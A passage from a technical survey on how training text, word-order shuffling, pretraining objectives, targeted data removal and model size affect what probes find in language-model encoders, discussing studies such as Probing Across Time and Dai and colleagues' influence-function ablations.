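However, a researcher who defines domains by clustering will mostly be varying the topic. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as tutorials and academic writing. Topic and format were almost independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Automatic clusters of the same pages matched the topics (0.46) far better than the formats (0.13).

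People do not fully agree on which domain a text belongs to. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 9,124 sentences with one of 11 genres and with a topic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five sentences. Agreement on ten broad topics was about 0.52 for both.

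Nearly all the experiments below define domains by the source of the text. Wikipedia and a collection of stories differ in topic, style, vocabulary and the number of facts they state, so if an encoder trained on one does better, the comparison alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

### RoBERTa trained on Wikipedia, news or stories

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, reproduced the pretraining of RoBERTa-base on a 205-gigabyte mixture of text. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 20,000 training steps, and more often near the start, and tested all 62. They then trained new encoders with the same settings on 12 gigabytes each of English Wikipedia, news, and web text chosen for its story-like style, saving between 52 and 71 checkpoints per run.

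Their tests covered several kinds of knowledge:

- Linear probes, from the suite by Liu, Gardner and colleagues, predicted parts of speech, short phrases, names and grammatical links from a weighted blend of the encoder's layers.
- BLiMP tested grammar, and LAMA mostly tested facts.
- Two further collections tested common sense and simple reasoning, also without training a probe.

In the reproduction, the average linear probe score reached 97% of its best value after 20% of the training steps, and the BLiMP score did so after 36%. Most factual and common-sense tests needed more than half of the training. Many of the reasoning tests showed no stable improvement. For example, the model did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of objects.

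Each of the three single-domain encoders also learned grammar before facts. The domain affected final scores least on the linear probes, somewhat more on BLiMP, and most on the factual tests. The encoder trained on stories usually learned slowest and had the lowest final scores. It improved very slowly on LAMA, perhaps because stories contain few of the kind of facts LAMA tests. More surprisingly, it also did worst on most of the common-sense tests, although researchers often use stories to study common sense.

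The linear probes' results may have stayed stable for at least two reasons. The first is that almost any large body of English teaches an encoder the same basic grammar. The second is that a probe is itself trained, which Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest is why BLiMP scores changed more. If two encoders arrange the same information differently, a new probe can adjust to each, whereas BLiMP uses the model's word probabilities as they are. The probes may therefore hide some real differences between the encoders. Their test sentences are also not neutral between domains, since the labelled data for short phrases and names come from news.

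Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, provide some evidence for the first explanation. They varied the text used to train the probe and left the encoders unchanged. Their linear probes were trained on arguments about some topics, such as gun control, and tested on arguments about others, such as nuclear energy. Averaged over seven encoders and one set of fixed word vectors, F1 scores were lower than for probes trained and tested on the same topics. The drop was only 0.5 points for parts of speech and 1.2 for grammatical links, but 4.5 for names and 11.0 for whether an argument was for or against. So the vectors seem to represent grammar in much the same way whatever the topic.

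This robustness depends partly on shared vocabulary. When the training and test topics differed, about 81% of the part-of-speech test items were words that also appeared in the probe's training data. On the rest, the five encoders that Waldis and colleagues examined scored an average of 14 points below their overall result. The text also consisted entirely of arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well probes transfer between genres.

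### Diversity and quantity

Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared encoders trained on 4 gigabytes of Wikipedia, the full 12 gigabytes, and 36 gigabytes of Wikipedia, news and stories. Going from 4 to 12 gigabytes did not substantially improve the final scores on any kind of knowledge, including the facts from Wikipedia. The 36-gigabyte encoder learned faster and reached higher final scores. They concluded that "diversity of data might be more important for pretraining than quantity."

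The step from 12 to 36 gigabytes changed both the amount and the diversity of the training text, so it cannot support the conclusion by itself. Two more encoders would have helped separate these factors. One, trained on 12 gigabytes split equally among Wikipedia, news and stories, would change the diversity while keeping the amount fixed. The other, trained on 36 gigabytes of news, could be compared with the 12-gigabyte news encoder to isolate the effect of amount.

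There is still a reasonable argument for their view. If tripling the Wikipedia text made little difference, tripling it again would probably make little difference too, so most of the later improvement should come from the new sources. But this argument applies only to corpora that are already large. At the full mixture's average number of tokens per gigabyte, 4 gigabytes is about 900 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues' curves for grammatical probes had nearly levelled off before that point. An encoder trained on 10 million words may well gain more from additional text of the same kind.

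The number of training steps was also fixed, so the smaller corpora were repeated far more often. By the same estimate, a million steps amount to roughly 140 passes over the 4-gigabyte corpus, 47 over the 12-gigabyte corpus and 16 over the 36-gigabyte corpus. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose the masked words in advance instead of drawing new ones throughout training, and argued that this hardly matters when an encoder makes fewer than three passes over its text. The reproduction stayed below that limit, but these encoders did not. Part of the advantage of the 36-gigabyte corpus may come from less repetition. Chance variation between runs could also contribute, since they trained only one encoder per corpus.

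*Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment that does hold the total amount of training text fixed. RoBERTa-style encoders trained on about 2.5 million tokens of speech to children, Wikipedia, or an equal mix of the two. On an English question-answering test, the mixture scored 51.95, compared with 38.54 for speech to children alone. On a French test of whether one sentence follows from another, the mixture scored 60.36 and speech to children alone scored 28.27. However, the mixture did not consistently beat Wikipedia alone on tests of meaning. Adding a second source helped when that source was the better one, but the results don't show a general benefit from diversity.

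*BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart to BLiMP, gives another comparison at matched sizes. Models trained on BabyBabelLM, which draws on several sources, including children's books and subtitles, consistently scored higher on grammar than models trained on captions of children's videos. The cause could be the collection's variety or simply better sources within it. Together, these results support the claim that once an encoder has a great deal of text from one source, text from a well-chosen new source is likely to help more than additional text from the old one. This is narrower than the claim that diversity helps in general.

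### When the test resembles the training text

Three of the factual collections in LAMA (Google-RE, T-REx and SQuAD) come from Wikipedia. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that this may explain why their Wikipedia encoder learned them faster than their news encoder. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced LAMA, reports that Wikipedia states these facts to varying extents. A Wikipedia encoder's training text may therefore contain the answer many times. The news encoder may have learned just as many facts, but about recent events and people that LAMA does not cover.

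A high score on LAMA thus combines two effects of the domain. Wikipedia may be good at teaching facts in general, and it also contains these particular facts. The 4-gigabyte result is hard to square with a simple version of the second effect, because three times as much Wikipedia text should contain more of the answers, yet the score barely improved. Perhaps the smaller sample already included most of the facts that an encoder of this size could learn. How often something occurs also matters. According to *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), models recall facts about frequently mentioned people and things better, and even large models struggle with rare ones. The same work notes that existing factual tests were not designed for removing the tested facts from the training text, which would be the most direct way to separate the two effects. (The next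 section covers experiments that remove chosen sentences.)

The vocabulary of a grammar test can also favour one corpus. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) trained small RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on either Wikipedia or transcripts of adults talking to children. Each English corpus had 4.3 million words. The two English RoBERTa models both scored 59% on BLiMP, but on subject-verb agreement the RoBERTa models trained on Wikipedia scored higher, by 6 points in English, 10 in French and 5 in German.

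Such a lead might only mean that the test used words more common in Wikipedia. Padovani and colleagues therefore wrote two new sets of sentence pairs to test agreement, one for each corpus, with nouns and verbs chosen to represent that corpus. Every word occurred in both corpora, and each set ranged from rare words to frequent ones. They tested only the GPT-2 models, which had generally done better. The table gives accuracy in percent.

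| Training text | Test words chosen from | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | Speech to children | 63 | 78 | 73 |
| Speech to children | Wikipedia | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Wikipedia | Speech to children | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75 | 88 | 82 |

Training on Wikipedia gave better results on agreement whichever words the test used, but the size of the advantage depended heavily on those words. In French, the advantage was 8 points with words from speech to children and 21 points with words from Wikipedia, so a test using only Wikipedia vocabulary would have exaggerated the effect of the training domain.

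Padovani and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text is part of the reason. Sentences averaged 25 words in the English Wikipedia sample and 6 in the speech to children, which also repeats words and phrases much more. A model can predict more of a repetitive text by memorising it, so it has less need to learn a general rule. But about 40% of the English speech to children consists of questions, and models trained on it did better on some tests of question grammar.

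Probing studies could adopt the simple safeguard of testing each model on material from both corpora, as *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) does for verb meaning. The researchers drew sentence pairs from held-out parts of each corpus and also tested models on pairs from a corpus the models had not been trained on, to check that the scores reflected more than patterns specific to one dataset.

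### Small specialised corpora

The best evidence that the domain can change what a linear probe finds comes from probing for properties other than grammar. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) trained encoders with BERT-base's architecture on seven specialised corpora. The smallest had 56,000 words of short questions, and the largest had 100 million words of online comments. The others contained film reviews, tweets, Wikipedia discussions, news and medical abstracts. For each corpus, they trained one encoder from scratch and another starting from the published BERT, which had already learned from general text.

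They then froze the encoders and trained linear probes for topic, sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) and toxicity. Each probe had between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples, in steps of 100, and its score summarised performance over all ten amounts. With so few labels, a probe has less opportunity to make up for a poor representation. The texts used to evaluate the encoders were left out of pretraining, so an encoder could know the kind of text but not the exact passages. These are the results for three tasks on text from the matching corpus, using the last layer and the longest training run reported:

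| Task | Specialised text only | General text only | General, then specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (accuracy) | 84.1 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets (accuracy) | 71.9 | 71.8 | 77.5 |
| Toxicity in Wikipedia discussions (F1) | 50.5 | 50.1 | 54.7 |

The encoder trained only on film reviews scored higher than BERT, although its corpus has 18 million words, about 180 times fewer than BERT's. It did so only with enough training, as its score rose from 61.7 after 40 passes over the reviews to 84.1 by 80 passes. The 56,000 words of questions were too few to train an encoder this way.

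Results were mixed when the specialised text did not match the task. Further training on it sometimes improved on BERT and sometimes made the probe worse. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni thought this might depend on how similar the two kinds of text were, and they compared them using n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words. Their first measure, coverage, is the share of the task's distinct n-grams that also occur in the specialised corpus:

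coverage = |Nₜ ∩ N꜀| / |Nₜ|

Nₜ is the set of n-grams in the task's text and N꜀ the set in the corpus. If the task's text has 1,000 distinct n-grams and 600 of them occur in the corpus, coverage is 0.6. The second measure compares how frequent each n-gram is, where Pₜ(n) and P꜀(n) are its probabilities in the two texts:

similarity = 1 − Σ Pₜ(n) · |Pₜ(n) − P꜀(n)|

Suppose the task's text has just two n-grams, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their probabilities in the corpus are 0.5 and 0.1. The similarity is 1 − (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82. Coverage gives rare and common phrases equal weight, while similarity depends mainly on the most common words.

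The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the change in probe scores after BERT was trained further on a specialised corpus. A correlation of 1 means the more similar corpus always brings the larger gain, and 0 means there is no such tendency.

| Measure | Tasks with two classes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Frequency similarity | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Two other methods, which check how well the arrangement of the vectors fits the labels without training a probe, gave correlations between 0.55 and 0.96. The pattern is fairly strong, but part of the correlation with coverage may reflect corpus size rather than similarity, because a corpus of 100 million words will contain more of almost any text's n-grams than one of 56,000 words. This is less of a problem for the second similarity measure, which uses relative frequencies, and its correlation across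 all tasks combined is lower.

None of the target properties was grammatical. Topic, sentiment and toxicity depend heavily on particular words, so an encoder probably benefits from having seen those words in similar contexts. Domain may matter less for identifying the subject of a sentence, since subjects work in much the same way in film reviews and news reports. These results are therefore compatible with the small effect of domain on Liu, Wang and colleagues' linear probes.

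### Biomedical encoders

Biomedical text is a harder test of that stability because its vocabulary is very different from that of books and Wikipedia. *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training* (2020) compares BERT with BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical articles. After both models were fine-tuned on nine general language tasks, BioBERT's error was 7.64% higher than BERT's in relative terms. The gap was larger on tasks that were already difficult for BERT, including CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

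BioBERT's CoLA scores might mean that specialised training weakened some of BERT's grammatical knowledge. But the scores come from fine-tuning, and CoLA requires one judgment about a whole sentence, so we can't tell from them whether a linear probe would find less information about parts of speech or grammatical links in BioBERT's frozen vectors than in BERT's.

Tests made for biomedical encoders tend to cover expert knowledge rather than grammar. *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (2021) introduced BioLAMA, a set of 49,000 facts from two biomedical databases and Wikidata, such as which drug treats a disease. It corrects LAMA's focus on encyclopedic facts, but its subject matter favours encoders trained on biomedical text. To find out whether specialisation changes the grammatical information in the vectors, one would train two otherwise identical encoders, one on biomedical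 text and the other on an equal amount of general text, and probe both on sentences of each kind with the same grammatical labels.

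## What removing or scrambling parts of the training text shows

In a data ablation, researchers remove or alter a chosen part of the training text, train the model again from scratch, and compare it with a model trained on the original text. This changes fewer features of the text at once than a domain comparison does.

In one large experiment, researchers shuffled the words of every sentence in the training text. The encoder became much worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs, but trained probes could still recover most of the grammatical links between words. When other researchers removed nearly every example of a particular grammatical pattern, language models often still learned it.

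### How a data ablation works

Researchers can rarely tell what a piece of training text contributed by comparing published models. RoBERTa outperforms BERT, for example, but the two differ in much more than their training text. Correlations within a single model can also be misleading. If a model answers best about the people its training text mentions most, the reason may be how often they are mentioned, or facts about famous people may be easier to guess. In an ablation, researchers change only the training text, so a difference in the results must come from the text or from chance.

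For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small left-to-right models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they picked 60,000 sentences that seemed to help the models learn it, then retrained the models without them. They also retrained the models without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. Each retrained model had the same starting weights, settings and order of training data as the original.

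The random removal is a needed comparison because losing any text can lower a score. Suppose a model scores 80% after training on everything, 78% without the random sentences and 70% without the chosen ones. Removing the chosen sentences instead of random ones lowers the score by 78 − 70 = 8 points, not 10.

Repeating the experiment with different starting weights helps rule out chance. If the choice of sentences made no difference, each of the five comparisons would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that the targeted removal would do more damage in all five would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. With only two comparisons, the probability would be 1/4, so the evidence would be weak.

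### RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, wanted to know how much of an encoder's success comes from grammar and how much from knowing which words tend to occur together. English relies on word order to distinguish "Mary pushed John" from "John pushed Mary", so they trained RoBERTa-base on text without its normal order. They started from 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia and made several versions:

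- In one, they shuffled the words within each sentence so that no word kept its place.
- In three others, they kept groups of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the groups.
- In the last, they drew words at random from the whole corpus according to their frequency. Names of several words stayed whole, but there were no real sentences.

They trained three encoders on each version and three on the normal text. Each run took up to 72 hours on 64 graphics processors.

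After fine-tuning on ordinary labelled text, the encoder trained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points below the normal one on average, while the encoder trained on random words scored 18 points below it. Even on PAWS, where two sentences may share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning, full shuffling reduced accuracy only from 94.5% to 89.7%.

But the encoders could also have learned word order during fine-tuning. To test this, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too and kept the test sentences normal. The normal encoder's accuracy on PAWS fell to 72.0%. So PAWS does require word order, and an encoder can learn much of what it needs from the labelled examples. On some other tasks, such as spotting duplicate questions, shuffling the fine-tuning text made little difference, which suggests the words alone were nearly enough.

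The researchers also trained probes on the frozen encoders to recover the grammatical links in a sentence. The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of links that a multilayer probe attached correctly. The last two come from tests without a trained probe, in which the researchers masked a word, such as a verb, and checked whether the encoder gave the correct form a higher probability than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50% on these tests.

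| Training text | Links, web text | Links, Penn Treebank | Masked verb, Wikipedia | Masked word, constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80.4 | 87.0 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Groups of four shuffled | 78.0 | 85.6 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Groups of two shuffled | 78.2 | 84.7 | 61.3 | 74.0 |
| Single words shuffled | 69.3 | 79.4 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 74.2 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

Shuffling groups of four words lowered the probe's score by one or two points, but it lowered the encoder's score by 24 points on verbs in Wikipedia sentences and by 17 on the constructed sentences. A third untrained test, on nonsense sentences, showed almost no gap between normal and fully shuffled training. Its results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion, with standard deviations above 11 points for both kinds of training.

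An encoder trained on shuffled groups scores nearly as well as a normal one, most likely because the probe learned much of the syntax itself. The probe trained on 12,543 labelled sentences of web text or 39,832 from the Penn Treebank, all in normal order. If the vectors encode which words a sentence contains and their positions, a probe can learn from the labels how English usually links them. The similar scores therefore don't show that the two encoders learned similar amounts of syntax.

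The results for random words support this explanation. That encoder was trained on no real sentences, yet the probe recovered 80.1% of the links in the Penn Treebank from its vectors. The normal encoder's score of 87% was only about 7 points higher. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the probe with a much stronger parser, this difference disappeared, and the parser scored 95.4% with the normal encoder and 95.8% with the one trained on random words.

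A simpler, linear probe also failed to distinguish the normal encoder from the one trained on shuffled groups of four words, recovering 66.5% of the Penn Treebank links from both.

The probes can still be right about which information is extractable, despite the gap. An encoder may represent which nouns are plural and where they appear without having learned which noun a verb agrees with. A probe can learn from its labels how to combine these facts, while the untrained test depends on the encoder having learned the agreement rule. The untrained test also puts the shuffled encoders at a disadvantage, because they had never been trained on normally ordered sentences.

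Shuffling the training text improved some probe scores. On the sentence-level tasks of Conneau and colleagues, a probe identified whether the object was singular or plural with 83.4% accuracy when the encoder was trained on fully shuffled text, compared with 75.9% when it was trained on normal text. Normal training was far better for detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, with 81.8% accuracy compared with 58.4%. These probes used only the last layer, but sentence structure is usually easiest to read from the middle layers, so the normally trained encoder may hold more information about structure than these probes detected.

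Codelength, which Sinha and colleagues measured for the fine-tuning tasks rather than the probes, separated the encoders more consistently. It was always shortest for the normal encoder, and the gap was especially large on tasks that depend on word order, such as PAWS. Normal pretraining therefore reduced the labelled data needed to learn these tasks, even where the final accuracies were close.

### How much word order the shuffling left

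Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text still contained clues about order. Sinha's team had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens of a word such as "souvenir" stayed together and in order. The encoder could learn from this that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also tend to keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

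Shuffling the tokens instead removed many, but not all, of these clues. Ravishankar and colleagues trained small encoders on 100,000 sentences to find out what remained. Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so a sentence's words are a clue to where it is likely to end. The encoder's position vectors showed a meaningful pattern when the researchers drew words at random from one distribution for short sentences and another for long ones, but not when they drew all the words from a single distribution.

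They also trained a linear probe to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 examples, it was right 81.5% of the time for the normal encoder, 66.0% for the one trained on fully shuffled text and 50.4% for an encoder without position vectors. The first two encoders receive each word's position as part of their input, so the probe shows only that they preserve it, not that they have learned what English word order means.

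The more important objection is to the choice of tasks. On six harder tasks, the fully shuffled encoder scored an average of 8.1 points below the normal one, compared with 3.3 points on the original tasks. In one example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", working out who "he" is requires knowing who did the explaining, which depends on word order. Fine-tuning did not fully make up for the loss. The claim that word order matters little in pretraining is therefore too strong, although a trained probe can hide much of the damage that shuffling causes.

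### Changing the objective and keeping the text

The training text may have less effect if the model's task gives it little reason to learn from that text. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, kept the text fixed and changed the task. They trained BERT-base five times on the same 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. One version learned to predict hidden words, and another to detect words that had been swapped or replaced. The other three had tasks that seemed to have little to do with language:

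- predicting the first character of a hidden word
- adding up the numerical codes of the word's characters, dividing by 5 and predicting the remainder ("cat" gives 99 + 97 + 116 = 312, so the remainder is 2)
- predicting a label from 0 to 4 that was assigned at random.

They then trained multilayer probes on the frozen encoders, using nine of Conneau and colleagues' tasks. The table gives the best layer's accuracy, in percent, for four of these tasks.

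| Pretraining task | Main phrases of the sentence | Neighbouring words swapped | Tense | Number of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 76.9 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Swapped or replaced words | 83.6 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| First character | 81.1 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Remainder | 81.4 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 89.1 |
| Random label | 71.4 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 74.3 |

Predicting hidden words had no clear advantage over predicting characters or remainders. The paper's text attributes the score of 83.6 for main phrases to the hidden-word task, but its table gives that score to the task of detecting changed words. Training on detecting changed words gave the best results for recognising swapped neighbours, which is unsurprising because the two tasks are very similar.

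Alajrami and Aletras took the results as a challenge to the idea that an encoder needs a linguistically meaningful task. However, predicting the hidden word's first character or the remainder rewards much of the same knowledge as predicting the word itself. Both depend entirely on the word, so the best way to predict either is to work out which words would fit the context. A person would find the remainder task baffling, but a network trained on billions of tokens can still learn from it.

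Only training on random labels teaches the encoder nothing about language. It clearly lowered the scores of the full-sized encoder, but not always those of smaller ones. In an eight-layer version, probes identified tense with 86.1% accuracy when the encoder had been trained on random labels and 85.9% when it had been trained to predict hidden words. A probe trained on 100,000 labelled sentences can evidently learn to identify tense from an encoder that learned nothing about tense in pretraining.

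The researchers suggested that training text and model size may matter more than the training objective. Their experiment cannot support the claim about training text, because all their encoders learned from the same corpus.

### Removing the direct evidence for a rule

Shuffling damages everything in a text that depends on order. To study a single rule, researchers instead filter out the sentences that directly demonstrate it. Anything the model still learns about the rule must come from indirect evidence in other sentences or from examples the filter missed.

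In *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt (2022) applied this method to encoders to study how they learn a rule for forming English questions that linguists have long debated. To turn "The man who has gone has seen the cat" into a question, English speakers move the second "has" to the front because it belongs to the main clause, giving "Has the man who has gone seen the cat?" A learner who had heard only simple questions might instead move the first "has" and say "Has the man who gone has seen the cat?" Children do not make this mistake, and questions that would correct it are rare, so some linguists argue that children must have an inborn preference for rules based on sentence structure.

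Warstadt's filter used an automatic parser to find sentences with more than one verb that could have moved and either a question mark or an inverted verb. On a treebank with human annotations, it caught an estimated 216 of 218 sentences with direct evidence, but it also caught 210 others. Missing some evidence would have been worse for the experiment than removing some harmless sentences. The filter removed 1.7% of the text in a billion words of books and Wikipedia.

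The experiment used 48 RoBERTa models, three for each combination of filtered or unfiltered text, written or spoken language, and four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt, 2023) reports that filtering did not affect scores on BLiMP, so it had not damaged the encoders' general grammar. Filtering slightly affected judgments of complex questions, but only for encoders trained on written text. Indirect evidence was enough to learn the correct rule only in the best case.

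Success in the best case shows that an encoder can learn the rule from filtered text, but not that it usually will. Warstadt asked how reproducible the best result was. The few examples the filter missed may also have helped. Warstadt estimates that models trained on billions of words have seen about a hundred thousand examples of direct evidence, so a filter that misses 1% of them would leave about a thousand.

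Most other filtering experiments described here used left-to-right models. According to Dai and colleagues, Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered Wikipedia separately for each of 15 grammatical patterns and found that removing all the direct evidence they could identify generally had modest effects. For a few patterns, including regular plurals and passives, the filter removed the construction only when it contained words from the test. For those patterns, the results show that a model can extend a pattern to new words, but not that it can learn the pattern without examples.

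Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied a rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days", in 100 million words of text. The construction is odd because "a" normally introduces something singular, but "five days" is plural. The researchers removed every such phrase they could find and trained left-to-right models on the remaining text. The models still preferred the construction to altered versions such as "a five beautiful days".

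After the first removal, the text still contained phrases such as "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural noun. When Misra and Mahowald removed related phrases as well, the models learned the rare construction less well, which suggests that the models had generalised from those phrases. This is stronger evidence than the first removal alone, because it identifies part of what the models had been learning from. But the researchers had to guess in advance which phrases might help.

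### Finding indirect evidence without guessing

Dai and colleagues avoided this guesswork by estimating how much each training sentence contributed to a model's success on a grammatical pattern. They used influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing one sentence without retraining the model:

change in test loss without sentence i ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The test loss is the model's error on BLiMP sentence pairs for the pattern, and N is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ lists how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on sentence i, and q does the same for the test. H⁻¹ accounts for how quickly the overall training error rises when the parameters change. The result is positive if adjusting the model to fit the sentence also improves its test performance, in which case removing the sentence should make the model worse at the test. The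 estimate is only rough for large networks, so the researchers used it to rank the sentences and then checked the ranking by retraining.

For each pattern, they discarded the direct evidence and selected the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that remained. For all 15 patterns and all five models, removing these sentences hurt performance on new sentence pairs more than removing matched random sentences did, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test hurt performance less, so familiar words do not explain the effect.

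Removing the indirect evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points on other patterns. The removed sentences were far more likely than random sentences to partly match the structure of the pattern they supported.

The largest drops in accuracy are less informative about how a model successfully learns a rule, because they generally occurred on patterns that the original models had not learned reliably. On one of these patterns, the original models scored only 31%, well below chance.

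For the five patterns with enough direct evidence, removing 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples did less damage than removing the same amount of indirect evidence. Direct examples may be useful but replaceable, since many other sentences can teach the same thing. So if a model still knows a rule after researchers remove the obvious examples of it, they cannot conclude that those examples taught the model nothing.

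The filtering experiments all tested which sentences a model preferred. They did not train probes on frozen vectors, so they don't show whether removing evidence for a rule makes information about it harder to extract. The shuffled-text results suggest that probes could give a different result from the preference tests, because a probe may learn the missing rule from its own labelled sentences.

### Tracing facts to the training text

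To remove the evidence for a fact, researchers must first find every passage that states it. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "Buffalo" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) indexes English Wikipedia by the person, place or thing each mention refers to. It combines Wikipedia's links with software that identifies names and matches pronouns and descriptions to what they refer to, covering about 400 million mentions in 3.6 billion tokens of text. In tests, at least 97% of the passages found with the index were relevant, even in long lists of results, compared with as few as 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names.

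The release includes the text, the index, 12 left-to-right models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, and about 4,000 checkpoints. Users can look up which passages a model saw between any two checkpoints. Gottesman and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was most closely related to the number of passages mentioning both the question's subject and its answer. For the most frequent facts, models also did better when more of those passages used explicit names instead of pronouns or descriptions. Both findings are correlations. To test whether the wording itself makes a difference, the researchers suggest replacing indirect mentions with explicit names and retraining.

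The released models are not encoders, but the index describes the text, so it would work equally well for training one. Researchers could remove every passage that mentions both France and Paris from one copy of the text, remove the same number of random passages from another, and train an encoder on each copy. Comparing the two encoders would help show how much of the Wikipedia encoder's lead on LAMA came from having seen the answers.

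## How probing results change with model size

Probes usually score higher on larger language models, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from size itself. Grammar scores on tests that compare sentence probabilities level off at around 400 million parameters, while some probe scores keep rising in models with billions of parameters. Nearly all of this evidence comes from left-to-right models. There is much less evidence for encoders, although there are now encoder families that would allow a proper test.

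### What changes along with size

In a size sweep, models differ only in their number of parameters, with the data and training recipe held fixed. Published models rarely meet this condition, and outsiders often cannot check whether they do. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) left four well-known model families out of one analysis in *ZhoBLiMP*, a study of Chinese grammar, because they did not know whether the models within each family had been trained on the same text.

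Larger models have longer vectors, so a linear probe trained on them has more parameters, even when the text is the same. The probe has one weight per tag for every number in the vector, plus one constant per tag. For 17 part-of-speech tags, that makes 17 × (768 + 1) = 13,073 parameters at BERT-base's width of 768, and 17 × (4,096 + 1) = 69,649 at a width of 4,096, which is common in models with several billion parameters.

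A linear probe on a wider model has more parameters, which makes memorisation easier. As long as none of the vectors is redundant, the probe can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 769 examples at width 768 and up to 4,097 at width 4,096. With 2,000 labelled examples, the probe on the wider model could memorise the whole training set, while the probe on the narrower one would have to find some pattern. The two scores therefore come from probes with different capacities to memorise. This difference does not always favour the wider model, because a probe that memorises may do worse on new sentences.

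Depth causes a similar problem. A researcher who reports each model's best layer gives a 28-layer model four times as many chances at a high score as a 7-layer one. Using the last layer throughout avoids this, but the last layer may suit some models better than others.

Total parameter counts can also mislead because they include the vocabulary table, which holds the starting vector for each token. In *Beyond IceBERT*, this table takes up about two thirds of the 12 million parameters in the smallest Icelandic encoder, but about 6% of those in the largest. The total grows 81-fold from the smallest to the largest, while the part that mixes in context grows more than 200-fold, from about 4 million parameters to 940 million.

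Finally, a fixed training recipe may suit some model sizes better than others. Larger models usually train best with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). If researchers use the same rate for every size, some models will perform worse than they could, but if they tune the rate for each size, the recipe is no longer strictly the same.

### Making the comparison fairer

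The simplest remedy for unequal widths is to shorten all the vectors to the same length before training the probe, so that the probe has the same number of parameters for every model. One way is to multiply each vector by a fixed random matrix that reduces it to, say, 256 numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between vectors and uses no labels. But it puts the larger model at a disadvantage, because shortening a vector from 1,792 numbers to 256 discards more than shortening one from 384. It is therefore best to report scores for both the full and the shortened vectors. If the larger model scores higher on both, the width of its vectors is unlikely to be the reason.

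Each model size also needs its own control task, to measure selectivity, and its own untrained baseline. Suppose a probe scores 94% on a small pretrained encoder and 88% on the same encoder with random weights, while the scores for a large encoder are 96% and 92%. The large encoder has the higher final score, but pretraining added 6 points to the small one's score and only 4 to the large one's. Pretraining also halved the probe's error rate on both, from 12% to 6% and from 8% to 4%. Whether the large encoder learned more, less or the same amount depends on the measure, so a study should publish all four scores instead of a single difference.

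Two models that differ only in their random seed, which determines their starting weights and the order of their training text, can score differently on the same probe. A comparison across model sizes therefore needs several pretraining runs at every size, which takes more compute than a single run at each. The MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT-base trained with different seeds, let researchers measure the variation between seeds, but only at one size.

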